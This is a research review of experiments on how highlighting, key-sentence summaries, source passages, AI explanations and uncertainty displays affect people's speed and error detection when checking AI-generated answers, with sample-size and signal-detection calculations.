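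Participants should be able to search the web, so they can use any time they save on reading to look things up. A single limit of 40 minutes for all 20 answers would let them use time saved on one answer to check another. The researchers should record reading and searching time separately, and ask about trust separately from whether participants accept the answers.

A rough calculation gives the number of participants. Suppose people miss 50 percent of the errors in key sentences when they read full answers, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 40 percent. For the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of judgments in each group is:

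n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2] / (0.5 − 0.4)²

The bracket is the sum of the two groups' variances, 0.25 and 0.24, and the result is about 385 judgments. Judgments by the same person tend to be similar, so they carry less information than judgments by different people. If each person judges four such errors and the correlation between a person's judgments is 0.1, the number rises by 30 percent to about 500. This requires 125 people per version, or 500 people in total. Paying them $15 an hour would cost about $5,000.

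Rahman and colleagues ran a study of similar size. With only 68 participants, they collected 448 sessions for each type of advice and found a clear ten-point difference in accuracy. They analysed some of their results with mixed-effects logistic regression, which can account for differences between people and between items. This method would also suit this experiment, because some planted errors will be much easier to spot than others.

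Comparing all three alternatives with the full answer requires a stricter significance level, which would raise the required sample to about 170 people per version. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall in missed errors from 50 to 45 percent, would take about 510 people per version even without the stricter level.

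## What experiments with highlighted text found about speed and missed errors

Apparently nobody has tested how key sentences from long answers affect checking speed and missed errors. But researchers have tested other kinds of highlighting on people who had to classify a text or judge an answer. Highlights often saved time, but in several of the studies they also made people more willing to accept what they read, including the errors.

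### Faster decisions without better ones

In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) controlled how good the highlights were. They paid online workers to answer one question about each text. For abstracts of scientific papers, they asked either whether the study involved older adults or whether it involved technology for online social interaction. For Amazon reviews, they asked whether the product was a book.

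The researchers got the highlights by having other workers classify the texts and mark the passages that supported their decisions. Two researchers then graded the 2,722 highlights as good if they contained enough information to decide, or bad if they could lead a reader to the wrong decision. In the main experiment, different groups of workers saw useful highlights on none, a third, two thirds or all of their texts. Another group saw everyone's highlights combined, with stronger colour where more people had marked the same words, and a comparison group saw plain text. In total, 1,337 workers made 14,085 judgements.

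Good highlights did not make people reliably more accurate. Median accuracy was the same with plain text as when every highlight was useful for both the question about social technology (67 percent) and the book question (94 percent). For the question about older adults, it rose from 67 to 78 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Bad highlights could make workers' decisions worse. On the book question, workers did significantly worse when only a third of the highlights were useful than in any other condition. On the social technology question, workers' decisions had an F1 of 0.72 with plain text, but between 0.18 and 0.55 on texts with misleading highlights. (F1 here measures how well people classified the texts, not how well a program chose sentences.) The figures for misleading highlights are rough because such highlights were relatively rare.

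Highlights saved time on two of the three questions. When all of them were useful, the median decision on a review took 9.5 seconds instead of 15.6. On the social technology question, however, the group whose highlights were all useless was the fastest, with a median of 18.5 seconds, compared with 32.5 for plain text.

Ramírez and colleagues suggest that these workers learned to ignore the highlights. That could explain why useless highlights didn't slow them down, but not why they were so much faster than people who had no highlights. They may have skimmed. On the same question, workers with highlights spent less time on long abstracts than on short ones, which also looks like skimming. So faster work doesn't prove that the highlights marked the right text.

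The largest saving came from a separate, smaller experiment with 76 workers. Each page had six long abstracts instead of three, and 83 percent of the highlights were useful. The median decision time fell by 44 percent, from 23.43 to 13.09 seconds, while median accuracy stayed at 67 percent. But many people gave up on the first page, and only 23 percent of the workers assigned to plain text went through with the task, compared with 41 percent of those assigned to highlights. The people who stayed for six plain abstracts were probably more patient than average, which could have made them slower. In another version, with three abstracts per page but twice as many pages, the time fell from 31.45 to 20.65 seconds.

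### Sentences chosen by summarizers

In the part of the study closest to key-sentence summaries, programs chose the highlights. Two of them, BertSum and Refresh, each highlighted the sentence it ranked highest. BertSum is an earlier version of the PreSumm summarizer that Potluri and colleagues later tested, and Refresh is the summarizer from Narayan and colleagues' comprehension test. A third program, a version of BERT trained to answer questions, received the workers' question and highlighted the passage that seemed to answer it.

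The table shows the F1 of the workers' combined decisions and, in brackets, the share of highlights that the researchers considered useful. The 8,129 judgements from 1,035 workers include some from conditions not shown.

| Highlights chosen by | Older adults | Social technology | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertSum | 0.831 (38%) | 0.684 (43%) | 0.891 (56%) |
| Refresh | 0.817 (24%) | 0.677 (18%) | 0.907 (62%) |
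| Question-answering program | 0.842 (49%) | 0.678 (40%) | 0.911 (59%) |
| No highlights | 0.858 | 0.733 | 0.938 |

Workers did slightly worse on every question with highlights from any of the three programs than with plain text. The drops were small, between about 0.02 and 0.06, and the accuracy of individual workers did not differ significantly from that of workers without highlights. But there is no sign in these results that the programs helped people decide correctly. Even when the researchers showed only the programs' useful highlights, F1 was higher than with plain text on just one question, by 0.005.

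Refresh's usefulness depended heavily on the task. Its extracts let readers in Narayan and colleagues' study answer most questions about a news article, but its top sentence was useful for only 18 percent of the decisions about social technology. A general summarizer is designed to pick out what matters most in the text, which may not be what the reader needs.

A key-sentence selector has an advantage here because it is usually given the question being answered. But the question-answering program was also given a question, and at best 59 percent of its highlights were useful. One reason is that when a paper had nothing to do with social technology, the program could still highlight a phrase that made it seem relevant. A selector that always has to pick a key sentence could likewise make an answer seem relevant when it never addresses the question.

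None of these workers had to find false statements. A sentence that shows what a paper is about may not help a reader decide whether the paper is right.

### Highlights that made wrong answers look right

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked people to spot wrong answers. HoT stands for Highlighted Chain of Thought, a way of prompting a language model. The model repeats the question with tags around the important facts, then works out the answer step by step, tagging the places where it uses those facts. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can match a price in the question with the same price in the calculation.

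The researchers collected 120 answers that models had written this way, half to arithmetic word problems and half to questions about a passage. Half of each set were wrong, and the mistakes were the models' own. For comparison, the researchers made copies of the same answers without the highlights. They randomly assigned 63 students to see either highlighted or plain answers. Each student judged ten answers, with up to two minutes for each and no outside sources or scratch paper.

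| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer (seconds) | 62.38 | 47.26 |
| Right answers accepted (%) | 78.82 | 84.48 |
| Wrong answers rejected (%) | 72.21 | 54.83 |

Students who read highlighted text were about a quarter faster than students who read plain text, and they recognized slightly more of the right answers. But they accepted 45 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 28 percent for the plain-text group.

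Two errors that students missed show how this can happen. One passage describes an American football game in which a kicker scored field goals from 46 and 19 yards in the fourth quarter, then ended the game with one from 37 yards. When asked how many he kicked in that quarter, the model's answer was two, and its highlights left out the third. In the other example, a model highlighted all the right facts about a fog bank crossing a city but miscalculated 17 times 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097.

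The students' scores varied widely, so the averages are uncertain. If the spreads that Nguyen and colleagues report are standard deviations across students, and the two groups were about equal in size, the 17-point drop on wrong answers has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the 6-point gain on right answers has a margin of about 12. The drop is therefore probably real, but the gain could easily be due to chance.

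The scoring may also have exaggerated the drop, because the researchers counted an answer as rejected if the student ran out of time. Plain text took longer to check, so this rule probably raised the plain-text group's accuracy somewhat on wrong answers and lowered it somewhat on right ones. The rule is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Even if nobody with highlights ran out of time, more than a third of the plain-text judgements on wrong answers would have to be time-outs, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 62 seconds.

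### What the time saved costs in missed errors

Whether these highlights helped or hurt overall depends on how many answers are wrong. If right and wrong answers count equally, accuracy is the average of the two rates, and it falls from 75.5 to 69.7 percent. The gain on right answers cancels out the loss on wrong ones when the share of right answers, *b*, satisfies:

b × (84.48 − 78.82) = (1 − b) × (72.21 − 54.83)

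This gives *b* = 0.754. So highlights raise overall accuracy only if more than about 75 percent of the answers are right.

Nguyen and colleagues make a similar calculation for 17 sets of test questions and estimate that highlights would raise people's accuracy by 3.33 points on average. The models got at least 80 percent of the questions right on most of the sets. On SpartQA, a spatial reasoning test where they got 47 to 72 percent right, the estimated effect is a loss of about two points. Part of the average gain comes from the models rather than from people's judgement, because the models answered more accurately when they had to tag the facts.

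Suppose someone checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and performs like the average student in each group.

| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 28 | 45 |
| Right answers rejected | 191 | 140 |
| Overall accuracy | 78.2% | 81.5% |
| Time spent checking | 17.3 hours | 13.1 hours |

Overall accuracy goes up because the person wrongly rejects 51 fewer right answers, although they also miss 17 more errors. Ignoring the time saved, this is an improvement only if missing an error is less than about three times as bad as rejecting a right answer. The person saves four hours, or about a quarter of an hour for each extra missed error.

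In terms of signal detection theory, sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 1.39 to 1.14. Bias, here the reluctance to reject an answer, grew from about 0.11 to 0.45. The students became more lenient and also seem to have got worse at telling the answers apart. These figures are estimates from group averages, and calculating sensitivity for each student before averaging could give somewhat different results.

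### The same shift with other kinds of highlights

An earlier study, *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020), found a similar change in people's mistakes but not the loss of sensitivity. Its 480 participants predicted how many other people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and some of them saw highlights on the words and phrases that a program had flagged as toxic.

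Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy. But when participants saw them without the program's prediction, the share of toxic comments they missed rose from 27.6 to 35.3 percent, and the share of harmless comments they called toxic fell from 17.9 to 13.3 percent. The program tends to highlight nothing when it classifies a comment as harmless, so participants may have missed more toxic comments because they took a lack of highlights to mean the comment was fine.

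When participants also saw the program's prediction, highlights cut the average time from 11.87 to 9.95 seconds per comment, but neither kind of mistake changed significantly. The prediction may already have had most of the effect that highlights have on mistakes, or that effect may be too small to show up consistently.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested highlights meant to make people more careful. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong. One group saw the words with the highest model uncertainty highlighted in red, with darker red for more uncertainty. Participants could follow links and search the web before deciding.

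Highlighting words in red as a warning made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0 percent of the time instead of 67.4 percent. They accepted 57.3 percent of the wrong answers instead of 51.7 percent, and 88.6 percent of the right ones instead of 82.7 percent. They were no more accurate overall and no faster than without the highlights. Some participants described the red words as a guide to what needed checking, but others disliked them.

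One possible reason is that people trusted the words without much red. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a way to estimate uncertainty for parts of an answer, warns that readers may assume someone has checked everything outside the highlights, though the researchers did not measure this. The paper adds that the method gives its lowest uncertainty to errors that a model repeats confidently every time, so some of the worst mistakes would look the safest.

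The next table shows the same calculation for all three studies. For the comments, a "missed error" is a toxic comment that someone judged harmless, and a "false alarm" is a harmless comment that someone judged toxic. Each cell gives the figure without highlights, then with them.

| Study | Missed errors (%) | False alarms (%) | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 27.8 → 45.2 | 21.2 → 15.5 | 1.39 → 1.14 | 0.11 → 0.45 |
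| Carton and colleagues, no prediction shown | 27.6 → 35.3 | 17.9 → 13.3 | 1.51 → 1.49 | 0.16 → 0.37 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, uncertain words | 51.7 → 57.3 | 17.3 → 11.4 | 0.90 → 1.02 | 0.49 → 0.69 |

Bias rose by about 0.2 or more in all three studies, even though one highlighted supporting facts, another suspicious words and the third uncertain words. Sensitivity fell clearly only among the students in Nguyen and colleagues' study. In the other two studies, people could tell the cases apart about as well as before but needed more evidence to object.

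### Interfaces that helped people catch errors

Highlighted text has also done well in tests of error detection. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check solutions to grade-school maths problems, with no time limit. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. They had to say whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, identify the step with the mistake.

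Students who read plain text judged 73.5 percent of the solutions correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for those who used an interactive version with highlights. The figure was 82.5 percent for an interactive format that presented the solution as a kind of computer code and 85.6 percent for one that presented it as a diagram. Average times were a few seconds shorter with the interactive formats, but the difference was not significant.

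The highlighted version differed from plain text in several ways, any of which could have produced the gain. It kept the problem on the left of the screen, with a short summary of the important numbers underneath. It gave each quantity its own colour throughout. It also showed the solution one step at a time, with buttons to move forwards and back. Students rated the step-by-step display more favourably than the colours, but their preference doesn't show which feature helped them find mistakes.

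The score also combines how often students rejected wrong solutions with how often they accepted correct ones. Nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 90 percent, higher than the average for any format. A format that only made students more suspicious would therefore look like an improvement. Ruling this out requires knowing how often students accepted the one correct solution. Zhou and colleagues chart those results but don't print the figures, and with roughly 30 students per format and one correct solution each, only a very large difference would show up reliably.

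Without that figure, the detection rate can only be bracketed. If *A* is overall accuracy and *a* is the share of correct solutions that students accepted, the share of wrong solutions they rejected is:

H = (A − 0.1a) / 0.9

Depending on *a*, *H* is between 71 and 82 percent for plain text and between 78 and 90 percent for the highlighted version. If both groups were equally good at recognizing correct solutions, highlights and the other features raised detection by about eight percentage points.

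The question about where the mistake was provides better evidence. Students with plain text identified the faulty step 66.1 percent of the time, compared with 79.3 percent for those with the highlighted version. Students who merely suspected every solution would gain little on this question, because they would still have to guess which of four to seven steps was wrong. So the interface probably did help people find errors, although it's unclear how much of the improvement was due to the highlights.

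*Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) reports a study in which bilingual people looked for errors in translations. Highlights pointed them to likely errors by marking phrases where the original and the translation seemed to differ in meaning. People who saw the highlights found more of the critical errors, and the improvement was significant for errors involving negation, which are easy to overlook. Some participants complained about false alarms and worried that they would pay less attention to errors in the unmarked text.

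### Highlighting the evidence

A reader who has the source behind an answer could also use highlights in the source. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), led by the same researcher as the 2021 interviews about long answers, tested this with summaries of science fiction stories that average about 5,000 words. The researchers changed one statement in each of 50 summaries, for example by swapping a name or adding a "not", and adjusted the rest of the summary to fit the change. They mixed these with 50 unaltered summaries and asked people to check them all against the stories.

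Some checkers had no hints. Others saw highlights on the story sentences most relevant to the statement, chosen by either a program or the researchers.

| Hints in the story | Accuracy (%) | Median time per statement (seconds) | Time for the first five (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 41.4 | 115.6 |
| Chosen by a program | 92 | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

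The hints did not improve accuracy, even when people had chosen them. This may be partly because checkers were right 93 percent of the time without help, which left little room to improve. The hints saved time at first. With the researchers' hints, checkers needed about half as long for each of the first five statements, but the advantage disappeared as they got to know the story.

People checking a chatbot's answer usually look up one or two claims and move on, so the times for the first few statements are probably more relevant to them than the overall median. But those times don't show whether hurried readers are as accurate as people who eventually read the whole story.

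Of five professional annotators who had used program-chosen hints in another part of the study, four said the hints were useful only sometimes. The hints worked best when the summary was mostly correct and close to the story's wording. They helped least with false statements, because there was often no matching sentence for the program to find and the annotators had to search the text themselves. Krishna and colleagues recommend reading the entire source rather than relying on highlights alone.

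### Why the results differ

The studies by Nguyen and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues show the sharpest contrast. In both, students checked mathematical reasoning with colours that linked the solution to the problem, and one researcher worked on both studies. Without highlights, the two groups performed similarly, rejecting 72 percent of wrong answers in one study and between 71 and 82 percent in the other. With highlights, one group did worse and the other apparently did better.

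Part of the explanation may be that Zhou and colleagues' interface revealed the solution one step at a time, which made it harder to jump from a highlighted number to the final answer. Students also had to name the faulty step, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked only for a verdict. Naming the step can't by itself explain the difference between formats, because the plain-text group had to do it too, but it may have kept students from using the highlights as a shortcut.

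The time limit probably also mattered. Nguyen and colleagues' students had two minutes per answer, which gave them a reason to use the highlights to save time. Zhou and colleagues' students had no limit, so they could use the highlights to read more carefully. This would fit the results, since highlights saved the first group 15 seconds per answer but made little difference to the second group's speed. People checking a chatbot's answer have no timer but are often in a hurry.

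The two studies also used different kinds of errors. Zhou and colleagues used solutions to which researchers had added one mistake of a known type, and nine out of ten solutions were wrong. Students who keep finding mistakes will start to expect them. Nguyen and colleagues used the models' own errors, including overlooking a fact in the passage, and only half the answers were wrong. In ordinary use, the share of wrong answers is usually even lower.

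Practice may also change the effect. In Ramírez and colleagues' main experiment, workers who saw highlights became less likely to make mistakes as they went on, while those who saw plain text did not. The workers judged at most 18 texts each, and the students in both maths studies judged ten. People who use highlights every day might learn when to distrust them, or they might stop reading the rest of the text.

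The effect of highlights seems to depend mostly on what they mark. Highlighting possible errors helped people find errors in the translation study. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, highlighting the facts an answer relied on made the answer more convincing, whether or not it was right. Highlighting a key sentence is closer to the second case, since it shows readers what the answer claims without giving them any particular reason to doubt it.

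## How other checking aids compare and what they do to trust

A key sentence shows a reader which claim to check, but it gives no evidence about whether the claim is true. Other aids add material such as a passage from the source, an AI's argument for the answer, or a warning about a possible mistake. Researchers have compared several of these aids and found that the ones people like best don't always help them catch errors.

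### Source passages and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, gave a language model three news articles about threatened animals. The model filled in five fields for each article, including where the study took place, what it found and what the researchers recommended. All 15 answers were accurate, so the team had the model write a plausible wrong version of each. One article reported that feeding the predators of the capercaillie, a large grouse, cut nest predation from 53 to 22 percent. The wrong version reported a 35 percent rise in breeding success and a 70 percent drop in predator sightings.

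The researchers randomly assigned 162 people in the United States to three groups of 54. Each person judged 15 answers, and on average 30 percent of them were wrong. The first group could open and search the full article. The second saw only three paragraphs from it, chosen by a standard search method that looks for words shared with the answer. The third saw only an explanation written by an AI model.

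| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement (seconds) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Answers accepted (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
| Trust in the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the supporting material (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

People with explanations accepted 86.5 percent of the answers, though only 70 percent were right. Speed and accuracy alone do not reveal this, because the explanations nearly halved the time people took and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

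The share of wrong answers that each group caught, *H*, follows from the formulas for accuracy and reliance in the section on testing. Subtracting one from the other and solving for *H* gives:

H = ½ + (accuracy − acceptance) / [2(1 − b)]

Here *b*, the share of right answers, is 0.7. A similar calculation gives the share of right answers that people accepted, and the two together give sensitivity and bias.

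| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (%) | 74 | 81 | 40 |
| Right answers accepted (%) | 91 | 84 | 98 |
| Sensitivity | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Bias | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

So people with explanations caught only about half as many errors as the other two groups. This matches Irons and colleagues' own tests, in which the explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the full-article group and 1.78 below the passage group on wrong answers alone. The gaps of 33 and 40 points in the table imply a standard deviation between 23 and 28 points, which is plausible when each person judged only four or five wrong answers. The passage group's seven-point lead over the full-article group is small by comparison and could be chance.

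Sensitivity was similar in all three groups, which suggests that the explanations mostly made people more lenient. Several of the highlighting studies show the same pattern. The estimate is rough, because when people accept 98 percent of right answers, lowering or raising that rate by one percentage point moves sensitivity to about 1.6 or 2.1. If more than 82 percent of the answers had been right and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the highest overall accuracy while still missing most of the errors.

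The instructions may have contributed to this leniency. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations, and it was prompted to "justify why this answer is appropriate". It still sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. The 40 percent may therefore include errors that the explanation pointed out. A model that looked for reasons for and against each answer might do better.

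People in the explanation group also trusted the answers more, although the answers were no better than those the other groups saw. They did not trust the explanations any more than the full-article group trusted the article. Across all participants, those who trusted the answers more also accepted more of them (correlation 0.57). The researchers suggest that people accepted more answers and then inferred that the AI was accurate. But the survey came at the end, so it can't show whether trust led to acceptance or the reverse.

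Participants rated the explanations 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness and the full article 4.1. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore choose the aid whose users missed the most errors.

The results are probably better than everyday use would produce. The researchers excluded responses from people who didn't open the supporting material or who rushed through an article, and many users of a real tool would do both.

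### Answers that combine several facts

Irons and colleagues also separated simple answers, such as the location of a study, from those that combined or summarized several facts, such as a list of threats to an animal. For simple answers, the three groups were about equally accurate. For combined answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

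The two short aids seem to have caused different mistakes. People with explanations accepted far more of the combined answers than the other groups, while people with passages accepted fewer than those with the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that some people may have rejected answers that the three paragraphs didn't fully confirm. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It may still matter for key sentences, because they often combine facts. The one about car sickness describes a conflict between signals and says that it causes the sickness, and one passage may support only one of those claims.

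### Copying from the source or from the answer

Like key sentences, the passages in this experiment are short, word-for-word extracts. But they came from the article, which existed before the AI's answer and could contradict it. A key sentence comes from the answer itself, so it provides no independent evidence.

The answers in the experiment were also short. Participants saw the claim on its own from the start, which is the most a key-sentence summary could have given them. The experiment is therefore evidence about what to show readers after they have found the main claim.

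How closely an answer follows its source also affects how hard it is to check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, define five types of answer:

- An *extractive* answer is a list of passages from sources, like a page of search results.
- A *quoted* answer joins exact quotations with a few linking words.
- A *paraphrased* answer gives the same information as the quotations it cites, in new words.
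- An *entailed* answer may leave out information or draw a conclusion from the quotations, but adds no new claims.
- An *abstractive* answer may also contain claims that no quotation supports.

The reader of a quoted answer only has to make sure that the quotation hasn't been taken out of context, while the reader of an entailed answer also has to follow the reasoning. For example, the statement that Jupiter's largest moon is 5,268 kilometres across is inferred from two quotations, one identifying Ganymede as the largest moon and one giving its diameter.

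Worledge and colleagues had people evaluate seven systems on four kinds of questions, including web searches and medical advice. As answers became more abstractive, people rated them up to 200 percent more useful but took up to three times as long to verify the cited information. The share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50 percent. Typical differences were smaller. The times cover only deciding whether a source supported a sentence, which is one part of catching an error.

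A key-sentence summary quotes the answer, but the answer may be any of these five types. Copying an abstractive sentence exactly doesn't make it easier to compare with a source. For easier comparison, a developer would have to make the model quote its sources in the answer, or find the supporting quotation and put it beside the key sentence.

### Whether the rest of the answer helps people judge it

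A key-sentence summary shown alone leaves out most of the argument for the main claim. That is a loss if the argument helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the evidence that it does is mixed.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's justifications help people judge its answers, using 19 undergraduates and 40 answers to competition maths problems. Each student judged eight answers alone and eight with the model's justification. They were right 83.6 percent of the time without justifications and 80.9 percent with them. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, so it could easily be chance. The students had to pass a maths test to take part and could probably solve many of the problems themselves. People checking answers in an unfamiliar subject may need the justification more. When three language models judged the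 same answers without reasoning first, justifications raised their accuracy from 55.0 to 84.8 percent.

Zhu and colleagues then used language models as judges in larger tests. Their measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It also gives equal weight to cases the judges had got right and cases they had got wrong when they had no justification. A judge that accepts every answer scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

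Answers from more accurate models tended to get lower scores on this measure, mainly because the judges missed more of those models' errors. On grade-school maths problems, the judges recognized some wrong answers without a justification. They still recognized 76 percent of these after reading justifications by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 26 percent after reading those by DeepSeek-V3. The 26 percent figure is based on few errors, since DeepSeek-V3 got 96 percent of the problems right. The judges could also reason before their first verdict, but not before the one they gave after reading a justification. Even so, a better model's rare mistakes may be harder to spot because the text around them is more convincing.

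In a part of the study that comes close to summarizing, the researchers had a model shorten justifications by removing repetition and padding while keeping every step. This lowered the scores on grade-school problems by 0.06 to 0.08 and had no consistent effect on other questions. Numbering the steps or making the style more formal didn't reliably help either.

Adding new information to the justifications did help. For maths, the researchers compared the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out disagreements, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, they added notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. These results are for AI judges, but they fit the CSIRO finding that people did well with passages from an independent source. Key sentences add no information,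 so they resemble the shortened justifications more than the annotated ones.

### Length and confidence

Longer explanations can make people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at judging whether those answers are correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to read an AI's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. In the experiment that varied length, 179 people judged 40 answers each. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 words for short ones. A third version had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

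People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. To see whether this confidence was justified, the researchers calculated how often a person gave a higher probability to a random right answer than to a random wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is not a meaningful difference.

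The full answers and key sentences in Potluri and colleagues' data differ similarly in length, so showing only the key sentences might reduce some of the unjustified confidence that comes from a long answer. Highlights wouldn't have this effect because they leave the whole text on the screen, and they reduced error detection in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

One reason for caution, though, is that the AI models wrote the short explanations from scratch instead of extracting them from the long ones. Participants also weren't supposed to look anything up, whereas key sentences are meant to leave more time for that. If people lose confidence in right and wrong answers equally, they will reject more of both. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, so explanations by current models might be more informative, or just more persuasive.

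People distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when the wording of an explanation matched the model's own confidence than they did with ordinary explanations. The researchers estimated this effect by keeping only judgements where the explanation began with something like "I am not sure" when the model's internal probability was low, and "I am sure" when it was high. A key-sentence tool should therefore keep any expression of doubt that applies to the main claim, even if it appears in another sentence.

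### Marking doubtful claims instead of main points

Some tools mark the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong. The tool described in *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) marks doubtful words, sentences and longer passages and ranks them by priority. It uses the probabilities that the model that wrote the answer assigned to its own words. The researchers labelled 7,059 pieces of text from 150 answers with the help of a web-searching AI, then trained a statistical model to estimate the probability that each piece was supported. A piece's priority is one minus that probability.

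The tool also marks statements that seem to conflict. In interviews before the tool was built, one reader noticed that a text said something had been observed in 1054 and later said it was first detected in 1968. A key-sentence summary with only one of those statements would hide the contradiction.

In a test of U-Lens, 18 people each checked two long answers. They used the tool for one answer, where it explained what might be wrong with each marked claim and suggested how to check it. They saw only a label of low, medium or high support on each sentence of the other answer, based on the same statistical model. Participants had to choose five statements to check in each answer, for example by opening a Wikipedia page, and then write a note for a teammate.

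| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on statements without errors (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct verdicts on checked statements (%) | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Quality of the note (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

People were faster with U-Lens and wasted almost no checks, but the ten-point gain in correct verdicts was not significant. The averages fit data from 16 people better than data from 18, and with 16 people the gain would be eight verdicts out of 80.

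Participants also found errors more easily than they recognized them. About 97 percent of the checks with U-Lens went to statements that contained errors, so someone who called every checked statement wrong would have been right that often. The participants were right 72.5 percent of the time, which means they failed to recognize about a quarter of the errors they checked. Key sentences could have the same problem, since a reader who is led to the right claim may still misjudge it.

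Thirteen participants said that U-Lens drew attention to details they would normally have assumed were right, such as a birthplace. Six worried that it broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One said that if an error were in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Mei and colleagues did not report how many errors people missed in the unmarked text. They also did not compare U-Lens with highlighted main points, so the study can't show which is better.

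### Uncertainty for a whole answer or for each step

Marks that show only how uncertain a model is may not help. In the medical study by Villavicencio and colleagues, red highlights on uncertain words made people accept more answers, including wrong ones. The researchers tried two other displays, each with 48 people. One showed a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and the other was a diagram with the main claim in the middle, linked to arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

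| | No uncertainty shown | One score | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (%) | 51.7 | 55.1 | 51.9 |
| Right answers accepted (%) | 82.7 | 76.6 | 82.0 |
| Confidence in own verdict (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 |

Neither display significantly changed how often people agreed with the AI, although both made them less confident in their own verdicts. The diagram also led people to search the web less often, on 24.7 percent of questions compared with 34.2 percent when they saw no uncertainty scores. They also clicked fewer links, but the paper gives inconsistent click rates for the diagram, so the search figures are more reliable.

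The diagram is the display most like a key-sentence summary because it separates the main claim from the supporting points. One person who saw it said they did not verify the answer because they "found the AI tool to summarize all key information". A tidy summary might therefore discourage the outside checks it is meant to make easier. The diagram also showed scores and counterarguments, so the study doesn't show how much of the drop was due to its layout.

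U-Lens may have worked better partly because it described a possible mistake, which gave people something specific to look up. Its participants also had to use all five checks, while those in the medical study could skip checking. Developers can't force people to check in everyday use, so they should measure how often people do.

### Choosing and combining aids

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people respond to AI errors, distinguishing between suspecting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and few measured suspicion or checking directly. Citations and visible inconsistencies tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong ones. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example,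 a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail, however, helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

This suggests that a checking tool should make it easier to check particular claims. Each aid contributes something different.

| Aid | What it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Key sentences | The claims that matter most to the answer | No evidence, and errors elsewhere may go unread |
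| Doubtful-claim marks | Places where errors are more likely | Unmarked text may look safe, including confident errors |
| Source passages | Evidence that can contradict the answer | May cover only part of a claim, and the source may be wrong |

A developer could combine the first two to decide what a reader should check first. A simple way to rank claims is:

priority = chance of error × harm if missed / time to check

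Suppose an answer's main claim has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and a background date has a 30 percent chance. Suppose also that an error in the main claim would do ten times as much harm, and that each takes a minute to check. Multiplying the chance of error by the harm and dividing by the minutes gives the main claim a score of 0.5 and the date 0.3, so the main claim should be checked first even though the date is six times as likely to be wrong. If the main claim took two minutes to check, its score would fall to 0.25 and the date would come first. Key-sentence labels can help estimate the harm, and a system like U-Lens can estimate the chance of error, although its estimates would need testing on the kinds of answers people will check.

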